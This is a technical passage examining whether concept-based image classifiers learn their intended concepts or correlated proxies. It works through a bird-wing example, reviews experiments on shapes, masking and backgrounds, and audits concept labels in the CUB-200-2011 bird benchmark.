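$$e(c,s) \le \frac{E}{q(c,s)}.$$

For the background detector, $E$ is 5%. The cell with red wings in the forest contains 47.5% of the images, so the error there is at most 5/47.5, or about 11%. Each conflict cell contains 2.5% of the images, so the same calculation gives a limit of 200%. This limit rules out no possible error rate in the conflict cells, and the detector fails on every image in them.

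The bound guarantees an error of at most 10% in a conflict cell only if the overall error is at most 0.25%, which means no more than two mistakes in the 1,000 photographs. Even then, the guarantee covers only these photographs. A claim about future photographs must also allow for sampling error, which is large in a cell of 25 images.

The same reasoning applies when the model meets the four cells in new proportions $q'(c,s)$. If each cell keeps its error rate, and no cell that occurs in use is empty in the validation set, the error in use satisfies

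$$E' = \sum_{c,s} q'(c,s)\, e(c,s) \;\le\; E \cdot \max_{c,s} \frac{q'(c,s)}{q(c,s)}.$$

If all four cells become equally common, each conflict cell grows tenfold, from 2.5% to 25% of the images. The error can then rise from 5% to at most 50%, and the background detector's error reaches that limit. If people intervene only on conflict cases, split evenly between the two cells, each cell grows twentyfold and the error can rise to 100%, as it does for the background detector.

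Gaps of this kind also appear in trained classifiers. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that ordinary training on Waterbirds gave a mean accuracy of 98.1%, but only 74.9% in the worst group. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the figures were 95.3% and 46.9%. These models predicted final labels, not concepts, but the same arithmetic applies. Researchers often weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data when they calculate the mean, as in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). The 56 waterbirds on land then count for 1.2% of the result, so a model could get every such bird wrong and still have a mean error of 1.9%.

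### Reweighting and its limits

If someone has recorded the background of each photograph, the developer can balance the validation set without collecting new images. Each image gets the weight $0.25 / q(c,s)$, which is about 0.53 in the two large cells and 10 in the conflict cells. The weighted accuracy is 50% for the background detector and 90% for the wing detector, so the developer chooses the wing detector.

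The weighted result is less precise, because it depends heavily on a few images. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted images would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{950 \times 0.526^2 + 50 \times 10^2} \approx 190.$$

The standard error of the wing detector's accuracy therefore rises from just under one percentage point to about 2.2. That is precise enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from 50%, but not from 88%. Adding more photographs of red wings in forests would barely help, because even unlimited images in the two large cells would raise the effective sample size only to 200 if the conflict cells still held 25 images each.

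Weighting can also reintroduce a skew. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) selects the Waterbirds model with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which is a stricter criterion than group-balanced accuracy. But it reports average test accuracy with the groups weighted by their shares of the training set. A "weighted" accuracy can therefore be balanced or deliberately skewed, so the reader has to check which weights were used.

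The choice of cells also matters, because weights based on the background correct only for the background. If the detector depends on perches, which appear in most photographs of red-winged birds with or without a forest, balancing the backgrounds leaves the correlation with perches largely in place.

Even with the right proxy, a cell may contain the wrong mixture of images. The weight of 10 treats 25 photographs as representative of all red-winged birds outside forests. If most of them show one species, the result may not hold for others. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably.

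Developers can also apply weights during training to make the model learn more from the conflict cases. Heidemann and colleagues tried this with computer-generated images in which a torus and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) usually appeared together. At a correlation of 0.94, an icosphere detector was right on 71.9% of test images in which the shapes were uncorrelated. Weighting the training images with only one of the two shapes 14 times as heavily raised this to 80.6%, still below the accuracy of models trained on uncorrelated shapes. If the correlation had been 1, there would have been no such images to weight. No weight can make an empty cell count towards the loss or the accuracy, so developers need new images to fill it.

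### Correcting the wing

Suppose the developer has chosen the background detector and connected it to a label predictor that distinguishes two invented species, A and B. The label predictor outputs A if "red wing" is 1 and B if it is 0. Whether corrections help now depends on something the concept labels do not record.

In a hypothetical dataset, species A makes up 90% of the birds in the forest and 10% of the birds elsewhere, whatever their wing colour. A photograph shows a bird without a red wing in the forest. The detector responds to the forest and sets "red wing" to 1, and the label predictor predicts A, which is right 90% of the time. A user sees that the wing is not red and corrects the value to 0. The prediction changes to B, which is right 10% of the time.

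Now suppose the species depends on the wing. Whatever the background, 90% of red-winged birds belong to species A, and so do 10% of other birds. For the same photograph, the model's first answer, A, has only a 10% chance of being right. The same correction changes it to B, which has a 90% chance of being right.

| What the species depends on | Conflict cases, before correction | Conflict cases, after | All images, before | All images, after |
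|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 90% | 10% | 90% | 86% |
| Wing | 10% | 90% | 86% | 90% |

Both rows have 95% concept accuracy and 0% accuracy on the conflict cases, so even a perfectly balanced validation set would not show which row applies. The label predictor doesn't show it either, because training leads to the same rule for both rows, whether it uses the predicted concept values or the true ones. To find out, the developer has to make the corrections and measure the answers.

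Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define intervention harm as the expected task loss after a correction minus the expected task loss before it. For a set $S$ of corrected concepts,

$$\eta(S) = \mathcal R_S - \mathcal R_\varnothing,$$

where $\mathcal R_S$ is the expected loss with the concepts in $S$ set to their true values and $\mathcal R_\varnothing$ is the loss without any correction. If the loss is the share of wrong answers, correcting "red wing" on every image has a harm of +4 percentage points when the species depends on the background and −4 when it depends on the wing. These averages look small because the correction changes nothing on the 95% of images where the predicted value was already right. A user who intervenes only on wrong values experiences the full swing of 80 points.

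With a linear label predictor, the mechanism is visible in one line. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, note that correcting concept $j$ from its predicted probability $\hat c_j$ to its true value $c_j$ moves the scores from which the model calculates its answer by

$$(c_j - \hat c_j)\, w_j,$$

where $w_j$ holds the weights that the label predictor gives to that concept. Suppose the score for species A is $4\hat c - 2$ and a positive score means A. A forest photograph with $\hat c = 0.95$ has a score of 1.8. Correcting the value to 0 moves the score by $-0.95 \times 4 = -3.8$, to −2, and the answer changes to B. As with the curved beak, the weight of 4 may reflect how well the proxy predicts the species, not how well the wing does.

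In the example, correcting a single hard-valued concept can change the answer only where the concept was wrong, so the harm cannot exceed five percentage points. High concept accuracy therefore limits the average harm in this case. Verghese and colleagues prove that the limit disappears when the loss has no maximum, as with squared error, and the model has extra unnamed numbers beside its concepts. For any concept error rate below one half, however small, they can construct a case in which correcting the concept raises the expected loss by any chosen amount. This happens because the unnamed numbers stay fixed while the concept changes, and the label predictor can be badly wrong about the new combination. The proof shows that such cases exist but does not establish how often trained models behave this way.

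### When concept accuracy is enough

Accuracy does establish alignment under some conditions. If a detector with hard values is right on practically every image in all four cells, its value for "red wing" stays the same when the background changes but the wing doesn't. The value switches when the wing changes. This meets the two conditions that Marconato and colleagues set for alignment, at least with respect to the background.

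The error has to be close to zero in each cell, not just equal across cells. The wing detector in the example is right 90% of the time with or without a forest, which suggests it doesn't depend on the background. But the 10% it gets wrong could still be due to another proxy, such as shadows on the wing. If a detector makes almost no errors in any relevant cell, a hidden proxy can have little influence on its predictions.

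The argument also holds only for hard values, because concept accuracy checks only the rounded prediction and misses leakage through soft values. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stores the name of a basketball team in the value for "young", because the team helps it predict that the person is male. That value could round to the right answer for "young" on every photograph and still encode the team's name.

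The labels must also be correct, because a detector that matches wrong labels perfectly has learned the mistakes. In the standard bird benchmark, as Saralajew and colleagues describe it, the labels give every bird of a species the same wing colour. A detector that recognises the species can therefore match these labels without finding the wing.

Coverage is the hardest condition to meet. The forest example has one proxy and four cells, but each further yes-or-no factor doubles the number of cells. Ten such factors and the concept itself give $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ cells, more than twice the number of photographs in the set. A developer therefore has to choose a few factors to check, such as the background, the species and the light, and assume that the rest do not matter. That assumption may be reasonable, but held-out accuracy cannot confirm it for combinations missing from the set.

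A concept that meets all these conditions is almost always right on the inputs the developer checked, so users will rarely need to correct it there. Its accuracy mainly supports what-if questions, where the user changes a value that was already correct. This argument for alignment doesn't apply to the concepts that people correct often, because those concepts are often wrong.

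## Do trained models predict concepts from correlated evidence?

The background detector in the forest example is hypothetical, and a real network might learn to detect the wing instead. Researchers have tested trained networks by deliberately creating correlations, covering the part of the image that a concept names, and changing the background between training and test. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and use networks that are now old. They show that concept predictors can rely heavily on correlated evidence, although some of the most striking numbers don't measure that reliance.

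### Birds without bills and shapes that come in pairs

Heidemann and colleagues edited the bill out of a bird photograph and gave the result to a concept predictor trained on the standard bird collection. The predictor still gave high values for concepts describing the missing bill. Two of these values stayed high even after the researchers removed the whole head.

A single photograph is weak evidence, so, as with the traffic signs, they also compared balanced accuracy on photographs where two attributes agreed with balanced accuracy on photographs where only one was present. Of the 5,095 attribute pairs they could compare, 4,011 had a correlation between −0.2 and 0.2, and 119 had a correlation above 0.6. The most strongly correlated pairs included a blue forehead with a blue crown and a yellow breast with a yellow belly. As the correlation rose, accuracy fell on the photographs with only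 one of the two attributes. For attributes that rarely occur together, accuracy fell on the photographs where they agreed.

This pattern is consistent with a model that predicts one attribute from the other. But a bird with a blue forehead and no blue crown belongs to an unusual species, and its photographs may be harder to classify for other reasons.

The traffic sign results show that such comparisons are hard to interpret. The researchers examined the numbers 1 and 2, whose correlation was 0.64. Accuracy for "number 2" was lower on signs with only one of the two numbers, which suggests that the model used the 1 to predict the 2. But editing the 1 out of a sign did not change either prediction much, whereas removing the 2 changed both. The outputs after removing the 2 also varied widely between five models that differed only in random seed, and in some models neither number seemed to matter.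 Comparing concepts in pairs can miss a proxy that is a third feature or a combination of features.

The researchers therefore generated images by computer so that they could control the correlation between concepts. Each scene contained two to four objects, and the concepts were six shapes: cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus and icosphere. Size, material and colour varied at random. They trained a network on 10,000 images in which the torus and the icosphere were correlated to a chosen degree, then tested it on images without that correlation.

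Accuracy for the torus stayed high at every correlation, but accuracy for the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, the same as between red wings and forests in the invented example. If each shape appears in half of the images, a correlation of 0.9 means that only 5% of images, or about 500 out of 10,000, contain just one of the two shapes. With less training data, the drop began at lower correlations. The researchers suggest that the absolute number of such images matters, so a correlation that does little harm in a large dataset may lower accuracy in a small one.

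They then examined a model trained on half of the data with a correlation of 0.89. On a test set with the same correlation, accuracy for the icosphere did not reveal a problem, but three other measures did: accuracy on images with only one of the two shapes, the share of correct detections that disappeared when the icosphere was removed from the scene, and the share of images in which the most influential point lay on the icosphere. This is direct evidence that ordinary held-out accuracy can fail to show that a trained model has learned a concept badly.

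The researchers also trained a model for each of the 15 possible pairs of shapes with the correlation set to 1, so the two shapes always appeared together or not at all. The accuracies below come from test images without the correlation.

| Pair that always appeared together | First shape | Second shape | Other shapes below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% | Sphere, 82.3% |
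| Torus and cube | 100.0% | 44.0% | Cylinder, 77.2% |
| Sphere and cube | 78.4% | 66.1% | None |
| Torus and cone | 77.5% | 67.2% | None |

The training labels gave the network no way to tell the paired shapes apart. In the first two rows, it learned the torus and used it for both concepts. In the last two, it learned some mixture of the paired shapes. It usually still learned the torus and the cone, probably because their distinctive outlines make them easier to learn.

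The 44.0% for the cube is worse than guessing, but it is what a torus detector could produce. If the test scenes contain two, three or four different shapes equally often, a perfect torus detector used to predict the cube would be right whenever both shapes are present or both are absent, which is 4/9 of scenes (44.4%). The "cube" value therefore behaves almost exactly like a second torus detector.

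The cylinder in the second row was not correlated with anything, yet its accuracy fell to 77.2%. When the researchers trained a separate network for each shape, the cylinder's accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, while the cube's hardly changed. Their explanation is that cubes and cylinders look similar, so a shared network normally learns features that help it recognize both. If the network never has to learn the cube, it also fails to learn those features for the cylinder. A developer who checks only the strongly correlated concepts could therefore miss a drop in accuracy on another concept.

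### What happens when pixels outside the concept change

Raman and colleagues tested whether concept predictors use irrelevant evidence, without specifying a proxy in advance. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine it, such as the tail for "tail colour". A concept predictor respects locality if its output for a concept depends only on that region, and they propose three ways to measure this.

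The first measure, locality leakage, keeps the pixels in the local region fixed and searches for the change to the remaining pixels that moves the concept value the most:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\; \max_{x'}\, \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big| \quad\text{where } x' \text{ equals } x \text{ on the local region of concept } j.$$

The first measure, despite its name, is separate from leakage in the sense of extra information in a concept's value. The second, locality intervention, compares the image with every other image in the dataset that has the same label for concept $j$, and takes the largest difference in the predicted value. Despite its name, it doesn't overwrite a concept. The third, locality masking, covers the concept's own region with a plain patch and then, separately, the region of an unrelated concept. If a predictor respects locality, its prediction should change with the first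 patch but not with the second.

The researchers began with artificial images that had one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shape at one position gave no information about the shapes at the others. They trained networks of three to seven layers, and all reached perfect concept and task accuracy. Even so, locality leakage was at least 0.4 in every model and above 0.9 in every seven-layer model. The researchers could almost completely reverse the deeper models' concept values by altering only irrelevant pixels.

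That result reveals little about whether models rely on correlated evidence, because neural networks are generally vulnerable to pixel changes chosen to fool them, and these images contained no correlation to exploit. In the same paper's masking tests on the artificial images, a seven-layer model seems to have relied on the right part of the image in ordinary use, even though it was easy to fool. Covering a concept's own position changed its value by 0.500 on average, while covering another position changed it by only 0.052. An ideal detector could also score 0.5 on its own position, because covering a square should switch "square" off and leave "triangle" off.

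The second measure has a different weakness: a noisy detector that uses only the tail would also score badly, because the measure requires two images to have the same label for a concept, not the same pixels in its local region. To test whether variety in the training data helps, the researchers applied this measure to models trained on between a quarter and all of the concept combinations in the original training sets. With half of the combinations, the largest difference averaged 0.06 on the eight-position images, and 0.14 on bird photographs and everyday scenes. More combinations gave lower values, which supports collecting varied data. But removing combinations also removed images, so part of the effect may come from having less data.

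Masking gives the most useful evidence about real photographs. The researchers blacked out the pixels around the known centre of each bird part, up to 30% of the image's width away, except those closer to another part. For COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with objects such as bowls and spoons, they covered the marked box around an object. The table shows the average change in a concept's value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

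| Images and model | Own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes, CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Artificial shapes, CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Birds, CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes, CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |

In the bird images, covering the part that a concept describes had almost the same effect as covering a different part. In one example, the model's prediction for "tail colour" did not change when the tail was hidden, and the researchers conclude that the model infers it from the body or head. The difference was clearer in the everyday scenes, but covering an unrelated object still had about two-thirds the effect of covering the relevant one.

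The masking results don't support Raman and colleagues' recommendation of CEMs, which they based partly on lower locality leakage (0.724, compared with 1.000 for the CBM, on the artificial images). On the same images, the CEM responded almost the same way whether the mask covered the concept's own position or another, while the CBM distinguished the two well. On the bird images, the CEM's values changed less than the CBM's under both kinds of patch, so it was also less sensitive to the relevant part.

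### A bound for concepts that predict each other

The paper also contains a theorem about how accurately a model could predict a concept it never looks at. Suppose the model predicts some concepts perfectly, and call a value of one of them a clue if it determines the missing concept's value with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If a dataset has many cherries and no strawberries, for instance, "red fruit" is a clue to "circular fruit". Suppose there are $s$ clues and each applies to at least a share $\beta$ of the images. According to the theorem, some predictor that uses only the known concepts has an error on the missing one of at most

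$$\epsilon \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

The proof constructs this predictor, which goes through the clues in order, follows the first one that applies and outputs "absent" if none does. The term $\alpha$ accounts for errors from misleading clues, and $(1-\beta)^s$ accounts for errors on images to which no clue applies. With ten clues that each apply to 30% of the images and are wrong at most 2% of the time, the error is at most $0.02 + 0.7^{10}$, or just under 5%. A model could then predict a concept with 95% accuracy even though no part of it responds to the concept directly.

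However, the proof multiplies the probabilities as if the known concepts were independent, and the bound can fail when they are not. Suppose the ten clues are copies of a single concept, present in 30% of the images. When it is present, the missing concept is always present too, and when it is absent, the missing concept is present half the time. Then $\alpha$ is 0 and the formula gives an error bound below 3%. But ten copies contain no more information than one, so any predictor that uses only them has an error of at least 35%.

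Bird attributes are often correlated with each other, as blue foreheads and crowns are, so the formula can't be applied to them directly. For a single strong correlation, the background detector is an example of the same point and doesn't need a theorem. The theorem also doesn't show that training finds such a predictor, but the artificial shapes provide evidence that it does.

### New backgrounds and noisy photographs

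The experiments so far measured concept values. The main results of two other experiments concern the final answer, although both experiments are often cited as evidence that concept-based models resist misleading correlations.

Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each of the 200 species had its own type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled which background went with which species, so the robins might all appear on grassy plains.

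| Model | Task error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 62.7% | none |
| Joint CBM | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 48.2% | 7.2% |

The ordinary network made fewer task errors than any of the CBMs on the original photographs, but many more here. The researchers explain that several species share each concept, so birds with red wings appear against several types of background, which weakens the link between the concept and any one background.

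The background determined the species in training, and all birds of a species had the same concept labels, so a network could have learned all 112 attributes from the background alone. Such a network would have assigned each test bird the attributes of another species and misidentified almost every bird. The CBMs identified about half of the test birds correctly, so they must have relied largely on the birds themselves.

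Their concept error was about 7%, or eight wrong attributes per photograph, compared with about 3% on the original photographs. The difference may not be due entirely to the backgrounds, because these models also learned from different, artificially assembled images. A fair comparison would use the same models on test images with the training backgrounds. In the table, a model that got about 93% of its concepts right still got nearly half of the species wrong, so concept accuracy is a poor guide to species accuracy here.

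In the second experiment, the shortcut was noise that people barely notice. In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022) added this noise to bird photographs and varied its strength by species, as might happen if some birds are harder to photograph. They then tested the models on photographs with the same link between noise and species, and on clean photographs.

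The ordinary network's task accuracy fell from 75.7% with the shortcut to 55.8% without it. The CBM's accuracy was 71.6% with the shortcut and 72.8% without it, so it did not depend on the noise. This was by design, because the researchers trained its concept predictor on images whose noise had no link to the species and used the biased images only to train the label predictor. The experiment shows that a label predictor restricted to clean concepts can't pick up a shortcut, but it does not test whether a concept predictor would learn one.

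Wang and colleagues later relaxed this condition by training the concept predictor on biased images too. Their models, which combine concepts with other evidence from the image, kept their advantage on clean photographs until the noise was completely tied to the species. They reported task accuracy in these tests, not the accuracy of individual concepts, so the results don't show how many concept predictions depended on the noise.

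Another test used chest X-rays, where models could use the patient's sex as a shortcut for diagnosing fluid in the lungs. Every method did worse when the correlation between sex and diagnosis was reversed. The "concepts" were 2,048 unnamed numbers from a network trained to detect an enlarged heart. A doctor could not have corrected any of them, so the test has little bearing on interventions.

### Hidden tails, whole-bird concepts and black patches

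When the tail is out of sight in a photograph, the colour of the chest may be the best available evidence for the tail's colour. Raman and colleagues suggest that such photographs may be one cause of the behaviour they found, because a model trained to predict the colour of hidden tails has to infer it from other parts. As with the background detector, using context in this way can make the model more accurate, but that doesn't mean a user's corrections will work as intended.

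Some concepts, such as a bird's size or overall body shape, also have no specific location. They can depend on the bird's whole outline, and its distance from the camera may matter too. Raman and colleagues treat the whole image as the local region of these global concepts. Every predictor automatically respects that region, so their tests cannot assess how models predict such concepts. The shape experiments avoid this problem because a cube is a distinct object that the researchers could include or leave out.

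The most serious objection to masking is that a bird with a black disc over its tail looks unlike anything in the training data. The concept values may change because the patch is strange, whatever it covers. Replacing black with the average colour of the training images gave similar results, but an evenly coloured patch is also unusual. The similar values of 0.113 and 0.107 for the birds therefore don't prove that the model predicts the tail from the part that the other patch covered, because the model could be reacting to patches in general.

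Absent concepts also pull down the average change, even for an ideal model, because covering a wing that isn't red should leave "red wing" at zero. The more informative test therefore looked only at tail concepts that the model had predicted with at least 75% confidence. The researchers covered everything within a given distance of the tail's centre, up to 30% of the image's width. On a square image, the largest patch would cover about 28% of the area. Even large patches didn't change these predictions much.

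The objection about strange images weakens this result less than it weakens the averages. An unfamiliar patch can explain why a prediction changes, but it less easily explains why the model still predicts the same tail colour when the tail is no longer visible. The missing bill is similar evidence, but from a single bird. Neither result shows what the model uses as a proxy, which could be the chest, the species or something else.

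The three objections don't undermine the shape experiments. Their main results come from complete, normally rendered scenes, and the concepts are separate objects. The model's reliance on context can't be defended either, because the model fails as soon as the context changes. However, the experiments are less realistic, because the researchers created one very strong correlation among six simple shapes, while a bird dataset has thousands of weaker correlations.

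### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues later studied probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of a finished network. For each of 148 concepts, such as "horse", they trained a probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it. They then trained a second probe to recognise images that the first had wrongly classified as horses, and it learned "horse" even though it was given no examples of horses.

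On balanced test sets, the first probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second 74%. The average cosine similarity between the two sets' weights was 0.62, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. For the "sink" and "toilet" probes, whose objects are often found in the same room, it was 0.44. Images generated to strongly activate the "car" probe contained roads and vegetation.

The probes had still learned something about their concepts. Shifting the network's activations in the direction of "dog" increased its predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with close to 50% for most unrelated classes. The experiment also probably overstates the problem for a CBM trained on thousands of labelled images, because fifty examples leave a lot of room for accidental correlations. Less data also meant more confusion in the shape experiments.

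All these results come from older networks, which limits how far the numbers apply today. The bird experiments with changed backgrounds and added noise used Inception-v3, the shape experiments used ResNet-18 and the probes used ResNet50, all of which appeared by 2016. A modern network may detect a wing more reliably and so rely less on a proxy, but it may also be better at recognising the species or the place. When two features have a correlation of 1, a modern network should still tend to learn whichever is easier for it.

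Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez reported more reassuring results in 2026. They trained several CBMs separately and connected the concept predictor of one to the label predictor of another, a combination that would fail if each model encoded the concepts in its own way. On the bird photographs with full concept labels, task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and no concept was predicted worse than chance. On an artificial task, they gave the concept labels less weight in training. The original models kept almost perfect task accuracy, but their predicted concepts agreed with the true ones only at chance level, and swapping the models' parts reduced task accuracy to chance.

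Swapping therefore detects models that use the concept values as a private code, but not a proxy that both models share. Two concept predictors trained on the same photographs may both infer the tail from the chest, in which case swapping them would not change the answers. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, also from 2026, acknowledges that the field still lacks a systematic way to tell whether a model has learned a concept as intended or through a spurious correlation.

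## What does concept accuracy on the standard bird benchmark measure?

Most of the bird experiments described so far use the same photo collection, CUB-200-2011 (Caltech-UCSD Birds). CBMs often get about 95% or more of its concept labels right. The meaning of that accuracy depends on where the labels came from.

### From 312 attributes to 112 shared labels

The collection contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, one crowdworker judged whether each of 312 attributes, such as a black leg or a spotted belly, was present. The worker also gave a certainty rating from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definite). The collection also records where 15 body parts are in each photograph and whether they are visible.

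These image-level labels are noisy. The workers were not birding experts, and Koh and colleagues note that some might call a belly red and others rufous, a reddish brown. To reduce the noise, they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph got it. They then dropped attributes that fewer than 10 species had after the vote, because a network would have too few positive examples to learn from. This left 112 attributes. All photographs of a species had the same 112 class-level labels, even if a part was out of sight or the bird's sex or age gave it a different plumage.

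The vote removes many mistakes, but it also removes real variation. In an example from Shin and colleagues, most photographs of the black tern show black underparts and a few show white ones, but the class-level label is "black" for all of them. A model that correctly predicts white underparts in one of those few photographs therefore loses concept accuracy.

Most of the 112 labels are "absent" for any given species. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, the labels fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour and size, and a species can have at most one label from each group. A predictor that always outputs "absent" would therefore be right at least 75% of the time. Koh and colleagues put the average imbalance at about one present label to nine absent ones, which would bring the figure closer to 90%.

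### A table with 200 rows

With class-level labels, the species determines all 112 concept values. A model could therefore recognise the species from whatever features work best, look it up in a 200-row table and copy out the concepts. As Saralajew and colleagues point out, such a model would reach 100% concept accuracy without checking the image for any of the concepts.

In the terms of the forest example, the species is a proxy that always agrees with the concept labels, so every conflict cell is empty. The cells are empty because of how the photographs were labelled, not which photographs were chosen. The terns with white underparts are in the collection, but their underparts are labelled "black". More photographs would help only if someone labelled them individually.

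The lookup works well even if the model misidentifies some birds. Koh and colleagues' ordinary network got 17.5% of the species wrong. Suppose that the species it chose by mistake differed from the right ones in 20 of the 112 concepts on average. A lookup table attached to this network would have a concept error of

$$0.175 \times \frac{20}{112} \approx 3.1\%,$$

which equals the lowest concept error of the three CBMs in the 2020 paper. Networks tend to confuse species that look alike, so the real difference could be smaller than 20 and the lookup even more accurate.

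A trained CBM has no explicit table, but it can learn the same shortcut by predicting all 112 concepts from features that identify the species. Its concept accuracy would be high whether it did this or examined each part of the bird separately. Telling the two apart requires images in which an attribute doesn't match the species, because a lookup table would still output the species' usual attribute. *SUB* (2025) provides 38,400 such generated images, 50 for each of 768 combinations of a CUB species and a colour, shape or pattern it doesn't normally have.

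### The same birds with different labels

Saralajew and colleagues investigated where the accuracy on CUB comes from, first by comparing the two kinds of labels for the same 112 concepts. The labels agreed on about 82% of image-concept pairs, so they differed on about 20 concepts per photograph. Keeping only the labels workers had rated as definite raised agreement to only 84% and discarded almost half of the pairs.

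In about 65% of the disagreements, the worker marked the attribute as present but the class-level label is "absent". Hidden parts can't explain these cases. They are more likely to come from variation within a species, votes split between similar colours, or workers' mistakes.

A predictor that reproduced what the workers saw would score 82% against the class-level labels. A model could score higher without using cues to the species, because the majority vote also corrects workers' mistakes. For example, a model that recognised wing colours better than an individual crowdworker could beat 82% by looking at the wings. A predictor that always outputs "absent" could beat it too, if absent labels are as common as Koh and colleagues' ratio suggests. Saralajew and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a model can score well above 82% only by using cues to the species.

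The researchers then trained a joint CBM and a CEM on each kind of label and tested each model against the kind it was trained on. The table also gives the AUC, the probability that a photograph with the concept gets a higher concept value than one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| Model | Labels | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Class-level | 94.8% | 89.4% | 72.6% |
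| CEM | Class-level | 94.9% | 90.2% | 76.9% |
| CBM | Image-level | 80.2% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| CEM | Image-level | 79.8% | 66.6% | 67.5% |

With image-level labels, concept accuracy is 80%, but the AUC is not far above chance. Much of that accuracy probably comes from correctly predicting that the many absent attributes are absent.

The models in the lower rows may be worse, or their labels may be harder to match. To compare the labels alone, the researchers scored the models trained on class-level labels against the image-level ones. Concept accuracy fell from about 95% to 81% for both the CBM and the CEM. A perfect species lookup would fall from 100% to 82%, so these results are close to what an imperfect lookup would produce. A model that recognised typical wings and beaks directly could get similar scores, so the results don't prove that the models use a lookup. Either way, an accuracy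 of 95% clearly doesn't mean that the model agrees with a person about 95% of what is visible in a photograph.

Next, the researchers tested how well the concepts alone identify the species by giving classifiers the workers' image-level labels without the photographs. The best classifier, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the test birds, compared with 0.5% for guessing. All four models in the table did much better, so they must use information that these labels lack.

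Some of that information may be legitimate. The workers' labels contain mistakes, and a yes-or-no label can't record the exact shade of a red wing, which a network can use. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as the middle of a reference band, not as a strict upper limit. The CEM can also use information in its concept vectors. With class-level labels, a linear classifier that used only the CEM's concept probabilities identified species with 69.7% accuracy, 7 percentage points lower than the CEM itself.

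This experiment also explains why researchers disagree about whether the CUB concepts are complete. Espinosa Zarlenga says they fully describe the species, and *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) uses class-level labels for this reason. Saralajew and colleagues call the set incomplete. The class-level labels are complete because each species has its own combination of values, but the labels for an individual photograph often don't determine the species.

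### Shrinking the view

If a concept predictor relies on cues to the species from all over the bird, limiting its view should remove some of them. Saralajew and colleagues tested this with BagNets, networks in which each feature depends on only a small square patch of the image. The score for concept $j$ is

$$s_j(x) = \max_{u,v}\; \hat z_j(u,v)^{\top} \hat p_j,$$

where $\hat z_j(u,v)$ describes the patch at position $(u,v)$ and $\hat p_j$ is a vector that the network learns for the concept. Both have length 1, so the score is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Because the score is the maximum over all positions, it comes from a single patch.

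The networks learned only from class-level concept labels. The researchers then froze the networks and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the 112 scores. The more species information the scores contain, the more accurate this classifier can be.

| Network | Patch size in pixels | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
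| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 76.2% | 16% |

A 33 × 33 pixel patch covers about 2% of each image. Restricting the network to patches of this size lowered concept accuracy by 5 percentage points but species accuracy by 29 points.

Smaller patches also make concepts harder to recognise, because a wing pattern may not fit into 9 pixels. Worse concept predictions contain less information about the species, so part of the decline may not come from removing context. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because models with similar concept accuracy can differ widely in how much information their concept scores contain about the species. A ResNet50 in the audit that used one shared set of features for all concepts had a concept accuracy of 82.5%, slightly below BagNet-17's, but 65% of the species could be identified from its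 scores, compared with 32% for BagNet-17.

Training BagNet-33 on the species labels as well raised its species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered its concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. In a separate test on a standard CBM, fixing the lengths of the feature and concept vectors reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4% but barely changed concept accuracy, which fell from 82.8% to 81.6%.

The audit did not test every combination of patch size, shared features and training method, and a BagNet differs from a ResNet50 in more than its patch size. The experiment therefore suggests that a wide field of view lets species information into the concept scores, but it does not show how much of the 72% is due to this. Saralajew and colleagues also note that BagNet-33's 43% is close to the 37% reference, but that reference comes from image-level labels. When BagNet-33 also learned from image-level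 labels, its scores identified only 25% of the species.

### Heads in place of wings

Because each BagNet score comes from one patch, the researchers could check whether that patch was near the right part of the bird. They looked only at cases where the concept was present, the model had predicted it correctly, and the relevant part was in view. The table shows how often the patch was within about 34 pixels of the part's recorded position, in images 224 pixels wide.

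| Part the concept describes | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
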